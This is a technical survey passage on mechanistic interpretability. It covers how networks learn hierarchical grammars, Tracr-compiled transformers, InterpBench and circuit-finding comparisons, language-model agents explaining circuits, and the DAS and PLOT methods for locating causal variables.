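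The architecture alone doesn't explain the success, because the lazy networks had the same filters and failed. Deep fully connected networks, whose neurons read the entire input, also learned the task, though they needed about 2^L times as many examples, which would be roughly 33,000 examples for the grammar above. Matched filters are therefore unnecessary for learning the hierarchy. However, the layer-by-layer sensitivities come from the matched networks, so they don't show which layer of a fully connected network would carry out each stage.

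### Transformers and the exact algorithm

Attention can connect any two positions, so a transformer has no tree built into it. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on a similar grammar with four levels, whose inputs are sequences of 16 symbols from a vocabulary of four. They trained some networks to predict the root of the tree and others to predict a masked input symbol.

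For such a tree, an algorithm called *belief propagation* calculates the exact probability of every hidden symbol by passing information up from the known symbols and then back down. The researchers could therefore check a network's answers and also compare its probabilities with the best possible ones.

They also controlled how much of the hierarchy the data contained, using a method they call *hierarchical filtering*. With filter k, the generator draws the symbols k levels below the root independently, given the root, and then expands them normally. At k = 0 the full hierarchy remains. At k = 2 the input consists of four blocks of four related symbols, with only the root linking the blocks. At k = 4 the only remaining structure is each symbol's link to the root.

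Networks trained on filtered data and tested on the full grammar matched the accuracy of belief propagation with the same filter. This match is stronger evidence than a high score, because the filtered algorithm is no longer optimal on the full grammar and the networks fell short by the same amount. During training on the full grammar, a network's predictions first resembled those of the most heavily filtered algorithm, then those of progressively less filtered ones, as the network added the levels of the hierarchy one after another.

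This is compatible with the convolutional result, in which all levels appeared together, because that experiment varied the size of the training set and examined fully trained networks, while this one followed a single network through training. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) reports that the sparsity of the grammar's rules also controls when transformers learn each level, and that they learn dense grammars one level at a time.

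To locate the levels of the tree within the network, Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained two-layer probes to predict each symbol's ancestors. In later layers, the probes could recover ancestors further up the tree, and the attention patterns were wider. But a probe for the ancestor of four input symbols has at most 256 combinations to learn and had 16,384 training examples, so it could easily have computed the ancestor itself once attention had gathered the four symbols in one place. The researchers respond that the same probe did worse on earlier layers. This shows that the necessary information became available later, but not that the network had already computed the ancestor from it.

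They had also given the transformer exactly as many layers as the tree has levels. They constructed a four-layer transformer that carries out belief propagation, but they present it as proof that such a network can exist and don't claim that the trained transformer works that way.

### When the shape of the tree varies

In all these grammars, a symbol's position reveals which group it belongs to. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) removed this cue by letting symbols expand into two or three others. A network then has to work out where each group begins, and the same three symbols may form one group or be split across two. A counting argument again predicted how much data convolutional networks and transformers needed.

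Varying the tree also moves the stages. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) trained transformers to predict the last symbol of a sentence and tested them all on sentences in which every expansion had three symbols. In a three-layer network trained only on such sentences, the layers matched the levels of the tree. After layer k, a linear probe could make the best prediction that k levels of rules allow.

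In networks trained on mixed trees, however, the most abstract hidden symbol that Parley probed became linearly readable around the middle of the network, and the second half gradually refined the prediction. The midpoint was near layer 3 in six-layer networks and near layer 6 in twelve-layer networks. The rules and test sentences were the same as before, but the number of layers was different. Parley could not get three-layer networks to reach the best possible loss on mixed trees, even after widening them. Knowing the grammar is therefore not enough to say where a network should compute each feature.

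### How depth aligns a concept across contexts

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) give an exact theory of a related property, the alignment of a concept's direction across contexts, which they call abstraction. For example, with images of red and blue squares and circles, subtracting the average representation of red circles from that of red squares gives a direction for shape, and the same subtraction for blue images gives another. The score α is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. At α = 1 they are parallel, which helps a linear probe for shape trained on red images work on blue ones.

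For a network of L hidden layers without non-linearities, the theory gives the final score of the last hidden layer as

arctanh α_last = (arctanh α_inputs + L × arctanh α_targets) / (L + 1)

where α_inputs and α_targets are the scores of the raw inputs and of the outputs the network learns to produce. The function arctanh stretches the scale near 1. If the inputs score 0.2 and the targets 0.9, one hidden layer reaches 0.68 and eight reach 0.87. Between the input and the last layer, arctanh α rises in equal steps, so layer 4 of the eight scores 0.65. Depth helps only if the targets score higher than the inputs.

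The derivation also assumes symmetrical data and equal growth in every layer. Yang and colleagues used images of coloured shapes to test its predictions on small ResNets, which are convolutional networks with non-linearities and skip connections. Averaged over 20 random starts, the last layer's score was higher in deeper networks, and the score rose from layer to layer in an eight-layer network. These results support the predicted direction of the effect but do not confirm the exact formula.

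In this theory, alignment grows smoothly, with no boundary for a method to find. Alignment is also a weaker property than ignoring synonyms. For example, a layer could place the four kinds of image at the corners of a square, with shape along one side and colour along the other. The shape directions are then parallel, so α = 1, but the layer still encodes colour. Changing an image's colour moves its representation as far, in average squared distance, as switching to a random image, so the layer's sensitivity to colour is 1.

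### Without a list of synonyms

Measuring synonymic sensitivity requires knowing the synonyms, which is easy in a grammar and hard in natural data. Sensitivity to small shifts or deformations is a partial substitute, because it can be measured on photographs without knowing their hidden features. Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, added blank positions to the grammar so that small shifts of the informative symbols left the label unchanged. Networks learned to ignore shifts and synonyms at the same training-set size. Image networks that respond less to small deformations also tend to be more accurate, which fits the idea that they have learned a hierarchy but doesn't identify the features.

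Translations are another substitute, because they express the same content in different symbols. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, built pairs of artificial languages that share their upper rules and differ in the lower ones. A transformer's representations of a sentence and its translation were most similar in the middle layers, which matched the prediction from a theoretical network based on belief propagation. An ordinary language model showed a similar pattern for English and Polish.

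The similarity was never perfect, because the network still needs the lower-level details to predict the next symbol. For the same reason, a transformer's synonymic sensitivity may stay well above 0 after it has computed the shared feature. Doshi and colleagues reduced this problem by subtracting from each layer the part that a linear map could predict from the previous layer. The remainder was more similar across languages in the first part of the network.

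Measuring distances between layers doesn't require knowing the synonyms. In the main example, grouping synonyms reduces the 8^8 inputs to 8^4 combinations of level-2 symbols, then to 64 combinations and finally to eight labels, and GW distance can respond to such changes. But a random sample contains few complete synonyms. Of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 inputs, only about 120 agree on all four level-2 symbols. The distances would mostly reflect pairs that differ in something the network needs, so the method would have to detect the grouping from partial overlaps. Adding copies of each input with synonyms swapped would make the grouping much easier to detect, but a researcher would need to know the synonyms to make them.

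## Transformers built to follow a known program

A random grammar specifies the hidden variables in the data, but not how a network computes them or in which layer. Researchers can control both by writing a program and turning it into a transformer, either directly with a compiler or by training a network to match the compiled one.

### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler for RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP variable is a list with one value for each position in the input. Elementwise operations change each value separately, as a feedforward layer (MLP) does. For each position, a *select* operation marks which positions to read from, and an *aggregate* operation averages a variable over the marked positions. Together, these two operations correspond to an attention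 head.

This program calculates, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)

The first line sets is_x to 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones. The third line averages is_x over the selected positions.

Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

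1. It draws the program as a graph, with one node per operation.
2. It works out which values each variable could take.
3. It translates each operation separately into an MLP or an attention head, using a library of hand-designed blocks.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers so that every variable is ready before another block needs it.
5. It gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, which nothing else may use in any layer.
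6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The network for this program has two blocks. Its first attention layer does nothing, because the program starts with an elementwise operation and every block starts with attention. The first MLP computes is_x, the second attention layer computes frac_prevs, and the last MLP does nothing. For the input x, a, c, x, the network adds these values to the stream:

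| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x, from the first MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs, from the second attention layer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

At the last position, the attention head gives each of the four tokens a quarter of its attention, so its output is the average of their values, (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1/2. To get these even shares, the compiler sets the attention scores of selected positions about 100 higher than those of unselected ones, which leaves unselected positions with almost no attention after the softmax.

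The designer therefore knows which number in the stream holds is_x, which layer writes it and which layer uses it. A method based on distances could still easily overlook is_x, because 12 of the stream's 14 numbers per position encode the input. Two positions with different tokens start at a distance of 2. If one of the tokens is "x", the first MLP increases this distance to only √5, or about 2.24. All other distances stay the same.

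### How compiled networks differ from trained ones

Most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, and each variable has its own axes in the residual stream. Trained networks probably represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap, which researchers call *superposition*.

Compiled weights are regular, which makes them unusually easy to read. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover RASP programs from the weights. The model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it wrote were functionally equivalent to the originals. An interpretability method could rely on this regularity and fail on an ordinary network, so Lindner and colleagues regard a test on compiled networks as "a minimum bar" rather than a full validation.

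Lindner and colleagues also tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream. They trained a single matrix to map it into fewer dimensions, penalizing differences from each layer's original output. The running-fraction network still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting network was almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layers' outputs and the originals was only about 0.8. The original used a separate dimension for each position a token could move to, while the compressed network stored the position as a single number. As with the board in the Othello network, the variable was present but encoded differently. They conclude that the compiler's labels are no longer an exact ground truth after compression.

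### Training a network to follow the steps

Interchange intervention training produces ordinary-looking weights while keeping control of the computation. The designer assigns each variable V of a causal model to a set of network components, Π(V), and trains the network to respond correctly when researchers swap activations between inputs. For base inputs b and source inputs s, the loss is

L_swap = Σ_b,s Loss( H(b, s, V), N(b, s, Π(V)) )

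Here H(b, s, V) is the causal model's output on b when V takes its value from s, and N(b, s, Π(V)) is the network's output after the corresponding swap. If this loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* demonstrates the method on the small logic network with an IIA of 81.25%. The network computes "p and q" from two hidden numbers:

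v1 = 0.45p + 0.05q
v2 = 0.05p + 0.5q

The network answers "true" if v1 + v2 is greater than 1. When p and q are both 1, the total is 1.05, so the answer is right. Suppose researchers then replace v1 with its value from the input p = 1, q = 0. Since v1 is supposed to represent p, which is 1 in both inputs, the answer should still be "true". But v1 falls from 0.50 to 0.45, the total falls to exactly 1, and the network answers "false". A single training update on such a swap raised the main weights and lowered the threshold slightly, which brought interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) to 100%.

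### Components outside the circuit

L_swap only tests components that the designer has assigned to a variable. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the influence of the others with a three-node network that should compute 3x + 2 in only one node. Suppose the nodes hold

A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = −x

and the output is their sum. Since B and C cancel, the output is always right. With base x = 1 and source x = 4, swapping A changes the answer from 5 to 14, exactly as the causal model predicts, so L_swap is zero. But swapping B gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, although B has no role in the intended circuit.

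Their strict version of the training adds a second loss for every component U that has no counterpart in the causal model:

L_strict = Σ_b,s Loss( y_b, N(b, s, U) )

where y_b is the correct answer for the base input. In the example, the loss compares 8 with 5 and penalises the difference. A third term trains the network to give correct answers when nobody intervenes. The strict loss still allows a component outside the circuit to add a constant.

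Components outside the circuit often had large effects without the strict term. When the term was included, swapping any one of these components changed at most 1% of answers in all but two of the networks tested, and up to 9% in those two.

The result was much less clear when Gupta and colleagues replaced every component outside the circuit at once, each with its average activation. Accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. On the running-fraction task, no answers stayed within 0.05 of the correct value, although replacing these components one at a time had changed at most 9% of answers. Small shifts may have added up, and the researchers note that changing many components at once can push activations outside their normal range. They also report that 99% of the answers were within 0.5 of the correct value, but a network that always answered 0.5 would score 100% on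 that measure.

Training on one swap at a time does not rule out such joint effects. For instance, two outside components could back each other up, so that swapping either one alone changes nothing. For 69 networks added later, Gupta and colleagues swapped a random half of the outside components together. This detects backups, and also cancelling pairs like B and C whenever the half contains only one of them.

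### InterpBench and its realism

The resulting benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 networks, almost all of which implement compiled RASP programs. Typical tasks are removing repeated tokens and flagging spam keywords. One network follows a simplified circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" with "Mary". Gupta and colleagues checked the circuits of this network and 16 main program-based networks, and used those 16 to compare circuit-finding methods.

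They included the indirect-object network to show that strict training also works for circuits coded by hand instead of compiled from RASP. Its circuit simplifies one that other researchers had found in GPT-2 small. The original circuit is a doubtful ground truth because some components outside it affected GPT-2's answers more than some inside it. Swapping the first MLP changed 99.9% of the answers, but the original analysis did not cover that MLP, and later evaluations left it out of the circuit.

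To check how realistic the compiled and strictly trained networks were, Gupta and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same tasks using only inputs and correct answers. They first compared the weight distributions of the networks that compute the running fraction. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 6.87 between the ordinary and compiled networks and 0.16 between the ordinary and strictly trained networks.

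In the second comparison, Gupta and colleagues used a circuit-finding method called ACDC to remove components at a range of thresholds and recorded the remaining accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, the accuracies of strictly trained networks had a correlation of 0.80 with those of ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for compiled networks. Training without the strict term gave 0.86, so the term may make networks slightly less realistic, although the researchers consider the difference too small to support a firm claim.

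Both comparisons show a clear improvement on compiled networks, but neither is a very strict test. Shuffling all the weights in a matrix would destroy its function without changing their distribution. In the second comparison, accuracy falls in a similar way when ACDC removes components, but two networks that use different algorithms could show the same pattern. Sun and Toneva describe the InterpBench networks only as "claimed to be more realistic".

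### Which methods find the circuits

The methods tested on InterpBench look for the connections, or *edges*, that belong to a circuit. ACDC works backwards from the output, replacing the signal along one edge at a time and discarding the edge if the output barely changes. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components or edges to keep, with a penalty for keeping many. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all edges at once, and a variant with integrated gradients averages several gradients to improve the estimate.

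Gupta and colleagues scored each method by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The effect size below is the probability that ACDC scores higher than the other method when each is run on a randomly chosen network, counting a tie as half.

| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size in favour of ACDC |
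|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing on components | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.56 |

ACDC clearly beat component-level subnetwork probing and plain edge attribution patching. It did not differ significantly from the integrated-gradients variant, but 16 networks are too few to show that the two methods are equally good. Its advantage over edge-level probing is significant but very small. The paper reports using an unpaired test, but with 16 networks such a test could not give a p-value of 0.028 for an effect size of 0.54, so the p-values probably come from a paired test that compares the methods on each network.

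The ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues trained the networks. They found that the networks had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained them until every swap gave the right answer. Small gradients would put subnetwork probing and plain edge attribution patching at a disadvantage to ACDC, which doesn't depend on gradients. Earlier tests, which included circuits worked out by hand, had found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good. The hand-derived circuits may be wrong, so the disagreement doesn't show which ranking applies to language models.

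In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that three methods missed edges more often than they added spurious ones. Missed edges made up 72% to 81% of the methods' errors on the 16 main networks.

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) examined 84 program-based networks and excluded 48 because their circuits duplicated those of 8 others. Averaging a method's results over the full benchmark would therefore count some circuits many times. They also found one defective network.

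Tan and colleagues then applied strict training to 30 more programs. For 21 of them, the trained network failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program did not compile in time, which left 8. Programs that remain after this selection may be unusually easy to train a transformer to follow.

Tan and colleagues used the enlarged benchmark to train a graph neural network that predicts circuits in networks it has not seen. Its median score on 16 test networks was 0.946. When they stopped it from passing information between edges, the median fell only to 0.926, so the features of individual edges were nearly enough to identify the circuit. That could be a by-product of strict training, which suppresses the effect of everything outside the circuit, and the predictor might do much worse on a language model.

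### Explaining what each component does

After finding a circuit, researchers still have to work out what each component computes. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) extends InterpBench to test this. Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 84 circuits with 163 components. Each component has a written description and one of five role labels, such as "indicator" for detecting a property of a token or "aggregator" for summarising several positions.

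A language model agent receives the circuit and some examples of the task. It observes each component, proposes a role and writes code for an intervention to test the proposal. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent can make another, up to three in total. Two language models grade the written explanations, and the lower grade counts.

| Model | Correct role label | Quality of component description | Correct task description | Code that runs |
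|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The label scores are less impressive than they look, because always answering "mapper" for MLPs and "aggregator" for attention heads would score 0.64 without any experiment. Those labels are correct for 72 of the 120 MLPs and 32 of the 43 attention heads. Correct task descriptions are also weak evidence that an agent has understood the circuit, because the examples alone can reveal the task. On 31 tasks, the general-purpose agent Claude Code described the task correctly as often as the structured agent did with the same language model, but it performed an intervention in only 15 cases.

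The three stronger models usually proposed roles that fitted their observations, and most failures came later. Agents often wrote code with mismatched table sizes, or miscounted positions because of the marker at the start of the input. Others ran a test that could not answer the question. In the running-fraction network, for example, one agent planned to replace the attention head's output with its average, which can show that the head matters but not how it computes the fraction.

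On the same network, an agent explained the first MLP correctly. Swapping the MLP's output between "x" and other tokens changed the answer by 97% to 99% of the expected amount. The agent also described the attention head as favouring positions with an "x", which the graders marked as partly wrong because the program attends to all earlier positions equally. But Gupta and colleagues had constrained only the output of each head, so the trained head may not attend equally. The program is therefore a more reliable label for the head's output than for how the head computes it, and the head's actual attention weights would be a better basis for the grade.

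### Does failure here predict failure on real models?

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a "worst-case analysis". They argue that a method that cannot find the right circuits in these networks will not give faithful results in leading language models. The networks are small, and each carries out a single task, so they ought to be easy. (In that sense, they are closer to a best case.)

The argument works only for methods whose assumptions hold equally well in both kinds of network, and some methods depend on something the built networks lack. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders, for example, which try to separate features that share directions, because networks with one task have too few features for a meaningful result. A poor score for sparse autoencoders here would therefore be weak evidence about how well they work on language models. A method could likewise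 fail on InterpBench because of small gradients and still work elsewhere.

Doing well on this benchmark is not strong evidence that a method will work on ordinary language models either. Strict training discourages the backup components that ordinary language models often contain. It also assigns each step to the same layer as in the compiled network, which would favor methods that expect sharp boundaries between stages. In the GPT-2 model that learned to sum three numbers, the change between stages was gradual. Because strict training constrains whole heads and MLPs, the benchmark cannot yet test methods that look for variables in particular directions inside them, such as distributed alignment search.

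Khan and colleagues made a small direct comparison by running their agent on ten components that Llama-3-8B uses, or appears to use, to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight correctly and two partly. GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best explanation scores on the benchmark, got only one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a component whose activity correlated with the answer for a cause of it. The comparison covers only one circuit, and the reference answers come from the researchers' own interventions, but it suggests that a high score on built networks may not carry over to trained ones. Khan and colleagues left out Qwen, the weakest model on the benchmark, because it had done so badly there, so the comparison doesn't test the claim about failure.

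## Matching known variables to network parts by their effects

InterpBench labels whole attention heads and MLPs, but a variable can also occupy a few directions inside a layer, spread over many neurons. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), the rotation search that Geiger and colleagues used on the equality and word-relation networks, looks for those directions. A newer method, PLOT, narrows down where to look. It also uses optimal transport, but compares how interventions change the output rather than comparing activations.

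### Finding a variable by rotation

A network with two hidden neurons shows why single neurons can be the wrong place to look. It computes "p and q" from inputs that are 0 or 1, using

h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q
h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

and answers "true" if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8, which is right for all four inputs. Let the base be p = 0, q = 1 and the source p = 1, q = 1. Giving p its source value should change the answer to "true". But if we swap h1, it rises only from −0.34 to 0.60, the total is 1.54, and the answer stays "false".

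The two neurons hold p and q rotated by 20 degrees. Undoing the rotation gives two coordinates that equal p and q. If we swap the first coordinate and rotate back, the total is 1.88 and the answer is "true".

DAS learns the rotation from examples. The researcher chooses a layer and a number of dimensions, k. For base activations h_b and source activations h_s, the swap is

h = h_b + W Wᵀ(h_s − h_b)

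where the columns of W are k perpendicular directions of length 1. Wᵀ measures how the two inputs differ along those directions, and W adds that difference to the base. Gradient descent adjusts W until the network's answers after swaps match those of the causal model. Unlike interchange intervention training, DAS leaves the network's own weights alone.

Geiger and colleagues searched a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on the hierarchical equality task of judging whether two pairs of objects either both match or both differ. Distributed alignment search (DAS) found both "this pair matches" variables in the first layer, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. The best scores were 57% in the second layer and 50%, or chance level, in the third.

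This method takes a lot of compute because every combination of variable, layer and k needs its own rotation. Trying ten values of k for two variables in a 26-layer language model means training 520 rotations.

### One carry, swapped by hand

*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) reduces this work by first measuring how each variable and each part of the network affects the output. One of its test cases, a network that adds two four-bit numbers, is small enough to follow by hand.

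The causal model adds from right to left, as people do on paper. At position i it has two input bits, A_i and B_i, and a carry C_i from the previous position:

S_i = (A_i + B_i + C_i) mod 2
C_(i+1) = 1 if A_i + B_i + C_i is at least 2, and 0 otherwise

C_0 is 0, and the output is the five bits C4, S3, S2, S1, S0.

Suppose the base is 5 + 3, or 0101 + 0011 in binary, and the source is 4 + 3. The lowest bits in the source are 0 and 1, so C1 = 0. The table shows what happens when this value replaces the base's C1, which is 1.

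| Position | A | B | Carry in, base | Sum bit, base | Carry in, after swap | Sum bit, after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The answer changes from 1000 (8) to 0110 (6), which also differs from the source's own answer of 7. The effect on the output, in the order C4, S3, S2, S1, S0, is (0, −1, 1, 1, 0). Taking C2 from the same source instead gives 4, with effect (0, −1, 1, 0, 0), and taking C3 gives 0, with effect (0, −1, 0, 0, 0). These different effects distinguish the three carries.

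The network is recurrent. It reads one pair of bits at a time, lowest first, and updates a state of 16 numbers after each pair. We call the four states h0 to h3. C1 should be in h0, but h0 also has to supply the sum bit S0. If we replace all of h0 in the example with the source's h0, the network gives the source's answer, 7, because the two inputs differ only in the bits it has already read. To get 6, we have to find the part of h0 that holds the carry without the sum bit.

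### Effect signatures and the coupling

PLOT records such effects for every variable and every candidate *site*, which can be a neuron, a group of directions or a whole layer. Each variable's or site's list of effects is its *effect signature*. For a site in the adder network, an effect is the change in the probability the network gives to each output bit.

Chang and colleagues used 128 base inputs, each with 26 sources. Eight sources flip one input bit each, and the researchers chose the other 18 to change a particular carry. For each kind of source, they averaged the effects over the base inputs. They then joined the 26 averages into a list of 130 numbers and scaled it to length 1.

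Averaging discards a lot of information. Over all 256 possible inputs, the average effect of each of the eight bit flips would be exactly zero for every carry, because each pair of inputs would occur in both directions, with opposite effects. With 128 base inputs, any nonzero averages for these flips depend on which inputs happen to be included, so the useful signal must come from the other 18 sources.

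Both kinds of signature describe changes to the same output, so PLOT can subtract one from the other and doesn't need GW distance. If u_i is the signature of variable i and v_j that of site j, PLOT looks for the coupling Π that minimises

Σ_ij Π_ij ‖u_i − v_j‖²

plus an entropic term that makes it easier to compute. A large Π_ij means that swapping site j affects the network's output in much the same way as swapping variable i affects the causal model's. Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions*, had already used optimal transport to relate two explicit causal models of one system at different levels of detail. In PLOT, one of the two models is a trained network.

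### When some sites match nothing

Ordinary transport requires every site to receive the same total mass, even sites unrelated to any variable. This does little harm when PLOT matches the three carries to the four states. Each carry has a mass of 1/3 and each state must receive 1/4. Each carry can therefore send 1/4 to its own state and the remaining 1/12 to h3, so the largest entry in each row still corresponds to the right state.

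With two variables and 26 layers, the requirement forces each variable to spread its mass over the equivalent of 13 layers, even if only one layer has the right effect. No layer can receive more than 1/26 of the total mass, so the best layer cannot stand out.

*Unbalanced* transport replaces the fixed total for each site with a penalty for departing from it, so an irrelevant layer can receive almost nothing. Each variable must still send out all its mass. In the multiple-choice task described below, Chang and colleagues compared the two versions by swapping each variable's six highest-ranked layers. For one variable, all six layers from ordinary transport scored 0% in all five runs, while unbalanced transport led to layer 17 or 19, which scored between 69% and 78%. For the other variable, both versions led to layer 24.

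### From a coupling to a tested intervention

The coupling only proposes matches. PLOT uses a second set of input pairs to turn each variable's row into a *handle*, an intervention that researchers can carry out on the network. If the chosen sites are all in one layer, the handle is

h = h_b + λ Σ_j w_j W_j W_jᵀ(h_s − h_b)

The sum covers the K sites with the largest entries in the row, and the weights w_j are those entries rescaled to add up to 1. Each term is the same kind of swap as in DAS, but the directions W_j are fixed in advance. They are either the network's neurons or *principal components*, the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The number λ sets the strength. With K equal weights and λ = K, the handle is an ordinary swap.

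PLOT tries a range of values for K and λ, keeps the handle with the highest IIA, and tests it on a third set of pairs. Chang and colleagues compute one score for pairs where the source changes the variable and another for pairs where it doesn't. A site that the network ignores would average 50% over the two groups.

The search can also go from coarse to fine. PLOT first matches variables to whole states or layers, uses calibration to pick the best match for each variable, and then repeats the matching within that state or layer. Researchers can instead run DAS within the chosen layer, which avoids training rotations elsewhere.

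### Equality and addition

| Task | Method | IIA | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality | PLOT, single neurons | 0.993 | 3.9 seconds |
| | DAS | 0.997 | 184 seconds |
| Four-bit addition | PLOT, coarse to fine, neurons | 0.792 | 20.1 seconds |
| | PLOT, coarse to fine, principal components | 0.936 | 20.4 seconds |
| | PLOT, then DAS | 0.991 | 15.2 seconds |
| | DAS on every state | 0.991 | 54.7 seconds |
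| Multiple choice | PLOT, coarse to fine, principal components | 0.861 | 67.5 minutes |
| | PLOT, then DAS | 0.875 | 25.3 minutes |
| | DAS on every layer | 0.896 | 510 minutes |

For hierarchical equality, Chang and colleagues trained a network of the same shape as Geiger and colleagues' and matched the two equality variables to all 48 hidden neurons at once. The handles were nearly as accurate as those from DAS, without any rotation. When Geiger and colleagues had searched for groups of neurons in their own network, the best group for the two variables scored only 60%. This was probably because they tried only neighbouring neurons within a layer, where the order of neurons is arbitrary, while PLOT can combine any neurons and adjust the strength. However, the two networks were also trained on different inputs.

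In the adder, the run that Chang and colleagues show in detail correctly placed C1, C2 and C3 in h0, h1 and h2. This is fairly easy in this architecture because h0 is the network's only record of the first pair of bits when it reads the second. Finding the carry inside each state is harder. Handles made of principal components needed only 1, 2 and 1 dimensions for the three carries, while handles made of neurons needed 8, 16 and 8 of the 16 dimensions and were much less accurate. A handle that covers a whole state also swaps the sum bit, which probably explains many of the errors.

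### Multiple-choice questions in a language model

The third task comes from *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). MIB has one track for finding circuits in language models and one for finding causal variables, with tasks such as arithmetic, indirect object identification and multiple-choice questions. Part of the test data is private. On the causal-variable track, distributed alignment search (DAS) did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. Researchers know which variables would solve each task, but not whether a given language model uses them.

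One question states that a banana is yellow and asks what colour a banana is, with the options A red, B blue, C yellow and D green. The causal model has two intermediate variables, the position of the right answer (third) and its letter (C). Changing the order of the colours, the letters or both gives three kinds of source input.

| Options in the source | Source's answer | Base's answer if the position is swapped | Base's answer if the letter is swapped |
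|---|---|---|---|
| A green, B yellow, C red, D blue | B | B | B |
| H red, T blue, P yellow, X green | P | C | P |
| H green, T yellow, P red, X blue | T | B | T |

The first source can't distinguish the two variables, but the other two can.

Chang and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per token in the residual stream. All their test pairs change the variable, so an unused site would score 0%. In the coarse search, unbalanced transport placed the position in layer 17 or 19 and the letter in layer 24. The causal model predicts this order, and a distance between layers could not have shown which variable was which.

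The better method depended on the variable, a difference the averages in the table don't show. DAS on every layer scored higher for the position (0.922 versus 0.764), while PLOT with principal components scored higher for the letter (0.958 versus 0.870). DAS may have done worse on the letter because it had only 200 pairs to learn its rotations from, or because it has no adjustable strength. Using PLOT to choose the layers cut the number of rotations from 520 to 20 and made DAS about 20 times faster, but lowered its score by two percentage points.

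Transport seems to matter less than the overall procedure. When Chang and colleagues repeated the coarse-to-fine search on neurons but ranked the sites by their IIA instead of using a coupling, the search scored 0.853 in 24 minutes, compared with 0.833 in 49 minutes for unbalanced transport. A different signature, based on how much each swap changed the model's whole output distribution, raised the transport score to 0.862, but the score fell to 0.009 when they used that signature to search all layers at once. An existing method that learns a mask over principal components reached 0.857 in 15 minutes, so PLOT's main advantage on this task is that it can guide DAS.

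### The objection from unrestricted maps

DAS and PLOT both treat successful swaps as evidence that the network computes a variable. A serious objection is that unrestricted maps can match almost any network to any algorithm, as Sutter and colleagues proved. Their theorem assumes that the inputs are countable, that each layer gives different inputs different activations, and that each layer can lead to any output. It also assumes that the network solves the task and that its layers allow the algorithm's steps to happen in the right order.

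Under these assumptions, a map can act as a lookup table. In the small modular task, for example, it could identify the input from the activations, calculate c1 itself and store the result in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the inverse map could turn the new combination of coordinates into activations that make the later layers give the required answer. The map would then do the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

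Sutter and colleagues also showed that gradient descent can find such maps. On hierarchical equality, a flexible map reached an IIA above 80% in a network with random weights. In a trained network, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in the first, as Geiger and colleagues had found, but flexible maps did almost perfectly in all three. A flexible map can therefore fail to show where the network computes a variable.

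One reply is to restrict the map. Sutter and colleagues tracked a variable for indirect object identification in a language model with 410 million parameters. The most flexible map had an IIA of nearly 100% throughout training, even before the model had learned anything, while the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. This suggests that linear maps measure something about the model. PLOT restricts the map further by using fixed directions and tuning only a few settings.

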